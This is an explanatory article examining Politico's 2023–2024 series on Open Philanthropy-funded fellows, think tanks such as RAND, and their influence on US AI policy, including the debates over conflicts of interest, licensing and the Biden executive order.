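# Politico's 2023–2024 series on effective altruism's influence over Washington AI policy

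## What the articles reported

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Politico published eight articles by its reporter Brendan Bordelon on the money and people connecting effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, with US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Bordelon argued that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for people across Washington who turned policymakers' attention to existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He argued that this focus might draw attention away from the harm AI systems already do through biased decisions, loss of privacy and misinformation. It might also lead to rules that helped the leading AI companies, a problem usually called regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped by or for the companies they should restrain.

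### The movement, the funder and the fellows

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. It took shape at Oxford University, and its early followers favored cheap help with measurable results, such as mosquito nets against malaria. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces its ideas to Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, and early research on AI's long-term impact at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Over time, part of the movement began to prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. One reason was longtermism, the view that future people should count heavily in today's decisions. On this view, even a small chance of losing a future civilization matters enormously if that civilization could hold trillions of people.

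Much of the money behind this work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its funds. It supports several causes, including AI, global health and farm animal welfare. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

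Outside funders had an opening in Washington because Congress employs few people who understand the technology. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own body of technical advisers, and staff budgets have tightened since. Travis Moore, a former legislative director for a California congressman, told Politico that about a decade earlier he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill and nobody in Congress could answer his questions. He took them to a big tech company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed nearly 100 fellows in congressional offices. Fellows of this kind work temporarily for a government office or think tank while an outside organization pays their salaries.

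Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the act's purpose more narrowly, as filling specialized federal posts with people from universities and think tanks, whose employers typically keep paying their salaries and benefits. When Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University joined the Biden White House under the act, Georgetown paid him, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month.

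### October 2023: fellows, grants and company ties

The first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, came out on 13 October 2023. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a little-known nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon).

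Horizon grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy offered under its own name. Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, was a political scientist who had helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown. While hiring there, he met people who knew AI deeply but had no policy experience, and he thought employing them was too risky. In *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had no legal entity of his own, so Open Philanthropy housed the fellowship while he ran it. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, look for a host office willing to take them, and then work there for a year or two, most on a base salary of $105,000. In its original call for applicants, which closed in September 2021, Open Philanthropy said congressional fellows could expect to do work such as briefing members,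 preparing hearings and drafting legislation.

Politico's figure of nearly $3 million for the first cohort matches the grant record, which gives $2,869,940. Open Philanthropy also listed where the fifteen 2022 fellows went. Ten joined think tanks, university centers and other nonprofits, and three joined executive agencies. Only two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

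By October 2023 Horizon had become a separate organization and its fellows had spread further on Capitol Hill. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on the Democrat Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young for his AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who came straight from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government license to build or release the most advanced AI models. Other current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, CSET and the RAND Corporation, a large, old think tank with close government ties. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two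 Horizon fellows.

Not all of these people worked on AI bills, and the article gives much less detail about what the fellows did than about who had one. Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and, Young's spokesperson said, had little to do with AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductors and research, and the committee had since hired that person full-time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

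It also did not establish how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, its first funder. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson would not give a total, and Zwetsloot did not answer the question. Tax filings have since supplied much of the answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on those filings, lists about $11.8 million given to Horizon in 2023 by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and other gifts that year totaling $140,000.

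The fellows cost less than the think tanks in the network. CSET got almost all of its money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $55 million ahead of its opening in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defense and foreign policy, received several grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One of them, in 2020, was specifically for its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. By Politico's count, RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and had then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Also in April 2023, his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott emailed several members of another philanthropic network a detailed licensing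 proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. Alstott wrote that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet.

Politico's count of the money given to RAND in 2023 omits a gift that appears in the grant records. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* confirms the $5.5 million of April 2023. Matheny put it into a training program in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security, which is broader than the research on "existential AI risk" that Bordelon described at one point. Another record shows $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the article. This gift is separate from the $10 million for biosecurity that Politico counted, though the two are easy to confuse because adding either to $5.5 million gives a little over $15 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* places the $10.5 million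 under AI, says that it followed the April support, and lists its uses, including RAND's graduate school and a new center for the study of China. The biosecurity gift has its own record, which names a different program officer and gives the amount as $14 million. Open Philanthropy may have added to that gift after Politico wrote about it. Even with Politico's lower figure for biosecurity, the 2023 gifts total $26 million, well above the "more than $15 million" that Bordelon repeated in later articles.

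In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, a software company that Moskovitz co-founded and was then running. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The links to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, were closer. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended both of the 2023 AI gifts to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. In September 2023 Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that has a say in who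 sits on the board.

The OpenAI money was a grant and bought no shares, while Moskovitz personally owned part of Anthropic. He told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

### December 2023: company money, RAND and a culture clash

In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, which Politico ran on 3 December, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit that has placed scientists in government offices for some 50 years, ran the program. Five of the fellows had PhDs and two had worked at big tech firms. They started in October 2023, working for the Senate Banking Committee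 and for five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, who already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised its chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. Over dinner in July, he told the head of AAAS that its next class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late for the debate on AI legislation. AAAS had the new program running within about two months. Mundie wrote to friends who ran the companies and added a small sum of his own. He said he had acted on his own initiative, and AAAS said no company had any part in choosing the fellows or their offices.

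Companies provided roughly 35 percent of the budget. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon that Zwetsloot described as leftover general funds. The small program thus drew on both EA philanthropy and corporate giving, the two sources of money Bordelon had been following. The corporate money was a departure for AAAS, whose main program, with more than 270 fellows that year, is funded mostly by the federal government, foundations and nonprofits. Corporate sponsorship of congressional staff was not new, however. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two tech fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook.

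Bordelon returned to Open Philanthropy on 15–16 December with "Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key roles in Biden's AI order". He reported that RAND staff had helped to shape the executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which, among other things, made developers of very large AI models report to the government. He had also obtained a recording of a meeting where other RAND employees voiced worry about the think tank's AI work. Two days later a colleague interviewed him for Politico's technology newsletter (Schreckinger, 2023, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*) and asked what was wrong with a think tank being close to government. Bordelon answered that moving from the White House to RAND was not unusual in itself, but that the link to an ideological movement with ties to the top AI companies had caused concern. He called RAND "one piece of a broader machine".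 He also said that even the movement's critics thought most of its people sincere, and he did not dismiss it as lobbying in disguise.

*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (26 December) covered a letter in which House Science Committee leaders from both parties questioned AI safety grants planned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two unnamed sources said one of the grants would go to RAND.

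The year's last article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, appeared on 30 December and dealt more with beliefs and manners than with grants. Bordelon described young, mostly white and male newcomers from elite universities, a group house in Northwest Washington, and a fervor closer to religious conversion than to policy work. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers in AI and biosecurity told him that the network was skewing the debate, and one called it "an epic infiltration". Some would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding.

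The feature is weaker evidence than the October article because so much of it rests on impressions and on sources whose reliability readers cannot judge. In October, Bordelon wrote of tens of millions of dollars for researchers at think tanks, but in the feature he wrote of hundreds of millions for think tanks and staffing programs. The sums he had itemized for CSET, RAND and the first fellows total about $115 million, so the larger figure must include grants that neither article lists.

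### 2024: lobbyists and a cryptocurrency fortune

On 23 February 2024, Politico published *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, which reported that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists.

On 25 March, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon 2024) traced the wealth of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to one gift, which had no connection to Moskovitz. FLI was best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research, and it wanted governments to require licenses for AI development. The gift came in May 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of Shiba Inu, a volatile "memecoin". FLI's spokesperson put the final value at $665.8 million. The institute had begun 2021 with $2.4 million, and in 2024 it still had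 only about two dozen employees.

Very little of the money had reached Washington by then. The spokesperson said that the vast majority had gone to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later grants, and to nonprofits that manage assets. FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023 and said it could legally spend no more than $1 million a year. Bordelon therefore based his case for FLI's importance mostly on what it might do next. He quoted Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder on FLI's board, as saying that he would now focus on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists.

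Buterin did not answer Politico's questions at the time, but he gave his own account two years later in a post that *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) summarizes. The founders of Shiba Inu had sent him a huge supply of the coin, and he gave half of it to FLI and a relief fund. Because the market for the coin was thin, he expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million at most. It got roughly $500 million. (FLI's own figure is higher, perhaps because Buterin was counting cash raised and not the value of the coins.) He says FLI then turned from technical research toward political advocacy, reasoning that artificial general intelligence was coming fast and that big tech companies were lobbying hard. Buterin said he was no longer aligned with the group. He fears that political campaigns with very large budgets solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and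 fragile". His account supports Bordelon's expectation that the money would move into politics, but it also means that Buterin had planned neither the size of the gift nor its use.

The last article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, appeared in May 2024. It reported that the other side, a campaign led by IBM and Meta against strict safety rules, was already winning over lawmakers.

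## The objections and the replies

Critics of the network made four main complaints to Bordelon: that the fellowships created a conflict of interest, that talk of extinction drew attention from the harm AI already does, that licensing would protect the largest companies, and that the network's money was steering research toward catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND mostly answered through spokespeople in a sentence or two, so their replies are often less developed than the case they could have made at length.

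### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directed congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organization funding them has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Stretton argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress to potentially write new laws".

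David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried about concealment. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the source of the money, and he wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using a supposedly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

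Remco Zwetsloot replied that Horizon's fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, that its fellows disagree about those risks, and that it does not direct them to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said his organization "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", even when Horizon's founders were running the program as Open Philanthropy consultants. Both men pointed out that TechCongress and the AAAS also fund fellows.

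The program's early documents are only partly consistent with these denials. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-run effects of technology. It also said it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included this language.

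The staff had been more direct a year earlier, in an August 2021 public question-and-answer session, *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*. They told applicants that the experience would closely resemble TechCongress and the AAAS program, but that selection would differ because they were "particularly excited" about applicants who, like Open Philanthropy, cared most about where a few technologies would lead in the long run. The program's account on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, also posted the essay prompts, one of which was about how applicants' "interests and plans align with Open Philanthropy's goals". Zwetsloot and Levine left out this difference in selection when they pointed to TechCongress and the AAAS.

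Levine's statement could still be accurate. Zwetsloot's team may have read the applications and arranged the placements while Open Philanthropy decided only what sort of person the program was for. But that is a large decision, and Luke Muehlhauser, the program officer for the fellowship, also sat on Anthropic's board by 2023. Zwetsloot's denial holds up if interest in a subject differs from belief about it, since someone can want to work on catastrophic risk and still conclude that others exaggerate it. The documents show a preference for people who shared the funder's interests, not a test of loyalty. They also come from the years when Open Philanthropy housed the program, so they cannot show how Horizon chose its fellows afterwards.

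Some later evidence supports Zwetsloot. In autumn 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. It told the newspaper that it does "not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices decide what fellows do. Yet Horizon's profile of one fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described work "supporting export controls" on advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists favor.

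Skaggs's suspicion of masking seems overstated. Four days after the October article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But Politico had found several of the placements, and one fellow's previous job at OpenAI, on Horizon's public website. Open Philanthropy had announced its first 15 fellows as members of "our Technology Policy Fellowship". The gap in disclosure was the amount of later funding, which neither Levine nor Zwetsloot would give. A lawmaker reading a fellow's memo might also not have known who paid its author, and a public web page does little to solve that problem.

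Stretton's rule is harder to answer, because most of the replies were about profit. Levine called it "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated the group, its funders or its grantees, and he said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described Jason Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" at Anthropic and said that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts. But Stretton's rule also covers policy interests. Open Philanthropy had said openly that managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology was among its top priorities and that it expected US policy to shape those effects. Its fellows therefore had a conflict under the rule, even if nobody stood to profit.

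But the rule would also disqualify many other fellows. A health foundation could not pay for someone to work on health bills, and the AAAS could not have assigned its company-backed fellows to work on AI. Congress would then have to do without these experts or hire its own, which Zwetsloot said he would prefer. Full disclosure to the host office and the public would be much less disruptive, and none of the replies contains an argument against it.

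### Distraction from current harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the closed Senate forum in September 2023. She described the network's fixation on speculative harms as "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers focused on extinction would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and would end up with policies that did not fit the problem.

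Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained why the two concerns might compete. Congress has a very short attention span for technology, he said, and people who work on it feel that "we get one shot". If so, the time Congress spends on rogue AI leaves less for a privacy bill.

Some members of Congress agreed. Representative Valerie Foushee, the senior Democrat on a House Science subcommittee, told an October 2023 hearing that existential risks were "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". She said they should not take priority over "concrete, tangible concerns" such as equity, privacy and cybersecurity. Representative Ted Lieu was more open to the possibility that future systems could do serious damage, but told Bordelon for *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that "very few" people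 were asking for rules on biased facial recognition. His remark is useful evidence because he heard directly from people seeking AI rules. Shortly before the interview, a researcher from the Future of Life Institute had pressed him to restrict open-source AI, meaning models whose developers release them for anyone to use and modify.

Hiday answered that analysts "can, and should, discuss catastrophic AI risks at the same time" as other effects. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said it was a mistake to read the group's focus on catastrophe as "a dismissal of all other research". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, also thought Washington could handle both, and said people who accused the movement of trying to distract lawmakers were "full of it". But in the same interview he called questions about racial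 bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI, which is roughly the view critics feared the movement's allies held.

Hiday's answer works better for a think tank than for Congress. RAND can hire a second team, and a CSET spokesperson noted that some of its researchers did emphasize present-day harms, but a senator with one technology aide has to choose which risks to work on. Nobody in either article measured whether attention to extinction displaced attention to other issues. Counting hearings, bills or staff time on bias and privacy before and after the fellows arrived would have been a start. Groups concerned with present-day harms also had some access to Congress. In late September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji complained that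 this loose alliance had far less money and coordination than the network, which can be true even if no one in the network ever argued against a privacy law.

### Regulatory capture

Critics and defenders of licensing agreed that it would cost AI companies money but disagreed about which companies it would hurt. To get a license, a company would have to pay for lawyers, safety tests, security and perhaps outside audits, and much of that bill would be the same whatever the company's size. If the bill were, hypothetically, $20 million a year, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Some start-ups would then give up or never find investors, leaving established companies with fewer rivals. The established companies also have the most expertise to offer a new regulator, so they may help write the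 tests that later applicants must pass.

Raji argued that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only "a subset of companies" could cope with it. Venkatasubramanian thought that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favor today's leading companies.

Levine argued the opposite. He said rules aimed only at frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller companies and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. In the example above, the large company would still pay its $20 million, while the start-up would pay nothing.

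Both arguments can be right, because they concern different start-ups. A start-up that sells a modest specialized product does better under a rule like Levine's, which exempts it, but one that wants to catch up with OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold and bear the full cost of complying, probably before it has the revenue to pay for it.

The design of the rule determines which effect is larger. A threshold based on the computing power used in training initially covers a handful of companies, but it reaches many more as computing gets cheaper unless the regulator raises it. Fees that rise with revenue hurt entrants less than flat fees do. An exemption for models already on the market would favor incumbents, as would a slow approval process, since a company with a product to sell has revenue while it waits. Limits on open-source release, which effective altruists and their allies also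 wanted, would hurt companies that compete by giving their models away. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said the open-source camp believed there was "a cabal to kill open-source AI".

Some supporters may have been partly aiming for fewer developers. Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" would be safer, and so are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. The leading companies benefit even if the people who hold this view are sincere.

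Dustin Moskovitz's pledge to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy answers the charge of greed, but not the regulatory capture argument, which is about how a rule affects competition, whatever its supporters want. He told Politico that he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety and security of powerful AI. If he keeps his word, a rule that helps Anthropic would not make him richer, but it would give his philanthropy more to spend on the same policies.

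The companies disagreed about licensing, which counts against the cruder versions of the charge, such as the claim that licensing was a scheme to enrich Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licenses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed them in June 2023, writing that licensing "looks like picking winners".

### Pressure on researchers and thin evidence

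In the December feature, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, made a more specific accusation. She had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which received extensive funding from Open Philanthropy. She said her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks", even if that meant neglecting other topics, and that they did so explicitly to win future grants from Open Philanthropy.

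A spokesperson for the center said its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the first grant in 2016. The spokesperson said the center does not direct its work toward existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to do so. The center had recently held a single meeting on AI and biotechnology, the spokesperson added, which Open Philanthropy did not fund.

The denial does not fully answer the accusation. Connell spoke of catastrophic risks, and a pandemic can kill tens of millions of people without threatening humanity's survival. The center could have no interest in extinction and still frame its research around catastrophe to please a funder. The point about 2016 is a better defense because it suggests that Open Philanthropy chose the center for work it was already doing. Emails or grant drafts might settle the question, but Bordelon cited none, and no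 other employee backed Connell's account by name.

Other researchers thought the evidence for catastrophe was weak. Two biosecurity researchers, whom Bordelon did not name, had seen little or no sign that current or future AI models would significantly raise biological risks. Another anonymous researcher said that Washington had skipped the work "that asks, 'Is there risk?'" and that officials were absorbing the idea through repetition. Raji attacked a study in which researchers funded by Open Philanthropy suggested that language models could speed the development of bioweapons. She said the information was already available through Google.

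Berger replied that data about catastrophes are "inherently limited because they haven't happened yet", but that the stakes are too high to dismiss the risks for that reason. He said critics had also called Open Philanthropy's pandemic work speculative until COVID arrived, when the organization wished it had done more sooner. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" and said he did not want to downplay it.

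Berger is right that a disaster can be worth preventing even if it has never happened. But the same reasoning supports spending on almost any imaginable disaster, so it cannot show which ones to fund. Funders need partial evidence to choose among them, such as whether a language model helps a novice more than a search engine does. Raji was in effect asking for this comparison, but her answer was about the models of 2023 and is weak evidence about stronger ones.

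Bordelon's sourcing on these points is uneven. The feature reports the views of at most four anonymous researchers. Their reason for anonymity is plausible, since groups linked to the movement funded some of their employers, but the feature has no example of a funder punishing a critic. Several of the named critics had left the movement or disliked it. Connell, the only named witness to direct pressure, also called effective altruism a "cult" and said she could recognize its members by their use of three initials as a name. These remarks show that she was not a neutral observer, though her account of Johns Hopkins may still be true.

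Much of the rest of the feature is about how these people live. Besides the group house, Bordelon's sources mentioned polyamory, and one said that the Bay Area is "very susceptible to cults". None of this bears on whether Open Philanthropy's money distorts research. The feature also describes many effective altruists as white and privileged, which proves nothing about their arguments. But Safiya Noble, who studies technology and race at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a point about policy when she said that Black lawmakers lead on near-term harms because Black communities suffer most of them. Her point is part of the dispute over distraction, and it would be just as strong if the network's staff were more diverse.

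### Reactions among effective altruists

Effective altruists disagreed about how fair the coverage was. On the EA Forum, one commenter on the October article accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage and of holding the movement's critics to a much lower standard than its defenders. Others complained that Bordelon quoted Venkatasubramanian asking how likely these catastrophes are and how anyone could know, as though the movement had not written extensively about those questions. Another thought Levine's argument about frontier rules was good and was frustrated that the article responded only that many experts disagreed. That complaint is only partly fair, since Raji had given a reason earlier in the piece.

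Commenters were more receptive to the conflict-of-interest objection. One thought it perfectly reasonable to raise the investments, board seats and marriage that tied Open Philanthropy to AI companies, and said that people who trusted the organization less were not acting in bad faith. The same person guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with other corporate and foundation programs in Congress. Another argued that Politico's facts about the money were true, even if it had slanted them, and that the movement wrote mostly for insiders, in jargon that outsiders couldn't follow. In early 2024, a longtime member who had compiled a list of the articles doubted that Bordelon was especially hostile, since he seemed to write similarly about other technology lobbies.

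People also disagreed about whether to answer at all. In *JWS's Quick takes*, the pseudonymous writer JWS (2023) warned on 5 November 2023 that people were starting to see Open Philanthropy as a "shadowy cabal-like entity", much as parts of the right see George Soros. JWS thought silence had already failed once, when the movement left attacks by Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member, largely unanswered. Richard Ngo replied that ignoring critics is a "really solid heuristic" when conflict drives clicks, and doubted that any response would have stopped Torres. Someone else suggested calm, boring, factual replies for readers who might otherwise take silence for guilt. Another commenter thought rebuttals missed the real problem, which was that people working on current harms believed, with some justification, that the movement had ignored them.

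Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND seem to have stayed close to Ngo's advice. They answered reporters' questions, but a separate public rebuttal of the Politico articles from any of them is hard to find. In November 2025, a newsletter from Open Philanthropy (2025) directed readers to new posts by Berger and the organization's president, Emily Oehlsen, which gave a general account of its strategy and why it funds work on both AI's benefits and its risks.

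The story lasted, as JWS had feared. Semafor's December 2025 article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes how allies of the accelerationists, who want faster AI development, encouraged reporters to look into effective altruists' influence on Democratic staff. Semafor's account of that campaign refers to Politico's 2023 report and repeats Politico's phrase that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon.

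## How far the network shaped policy

The Politico articles document the network's money and jobs much better than its effect on policy. Having people in the right offices is influence only if they changed a decision. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is the best place to look for such a change, because people at RAND, which Open Philanthropy was funding, helped write it.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

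Bordelon's article of 15–16 December 2023 relied on an unnamed AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Senator Ted Cruz described the article's contents in a September 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Matheny "openly admitted" days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. Cruz cites Politico for this, so Matheny presumably said it at the recorded internal meeting rather than in public. Cruz also cites Politico as reporting that Jeff Alstott, RAND's senior information scientist, and his colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which covers safety and security.

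The unnamed researcher objected to RAND's role as the "initial recommender for key provisions". Liberty Nation, a partisan news site, quoted the researcher's view that this made RAND an "influence operation" when it should have been helping the administration carry out its own priorities.

RAND described its role more modestly. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday says that RAND does research and shares it with policymakers. According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson acknowledged that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reports that by September 2025 RAND was saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had given technical advice "in response to requests from policymakers".

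Most of this is consistent. Matheny could have told his staff about work he had not done himself, and the White House could have asked RAND for a first draft. But according to a summary in Best of AI, an online digest, the Politico article said Matheny was involved in the drafting, which contradicts RAND's later statement. It is also unclear who had the idea of making AI developers report to the government. RAND had much more influence if it suggested the reporting than if it supplied details after officials had already decided on it.

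Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests.

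Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second or more also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

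### Alstott's testimony beside the order

Cruz claimed that the order "captures all six" recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing. Comparing the order with the six measures in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) gives a more mixed result.

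| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 of the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and identify customers running very large computations | Made owners report large clusters; told Commerce to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs | Close on reporting, partial on customers, none on security |
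| Developers should protect models from theft and leaks, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Made developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protection they had | Same number, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors should check models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Made developers report test results; gave nobody power to hold a model back | Weak |
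| Companies and agencies should have a legal safe harbor for sharing safety problems | Created no safe harbor | None |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and of gene-making machines should have to know their customers | Set up a framework encouraging customer screening; made federally funded researchers buy from firms that follow it | Partial |
| Firms should have to screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered sequence screening in the same framework, without setting a length | Fairly close, but mostly voluntary |

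The order thus dealt with the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none in full. Even the closest match, on clusters, differed in scale. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a reasonable round figure for the best chips of 2023, Alstott's 10,000 chips would reach 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is evidence of influence only if it would have been unlikely to appear in both documents otherwise. Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet built, so anyone wanting a round number just above existing models might have picked it. It could also have entered both documents through RAND's drafts. The testimony doesn't establish which came first, since Alstott may already have been working with the White House when he gave it.

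Some of the matching ideas already existed in government. The rules on foreign cloud customers build on Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. For gene screening, the 2023 order directs officials to incorporate "existing United States Government guidance" where appropriate. RAND may still have persuaded the White House to attach these measures to AI.

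Other people were giving similar advice. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists Gregory Allen and Dewey Murdick as the only witnesses besides Alstott. Murdick ran CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded, so his support would not count as fully independent. Leading developers had also promised outside testing of their models before release, in July 2023 after talks with the White House, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on the order.

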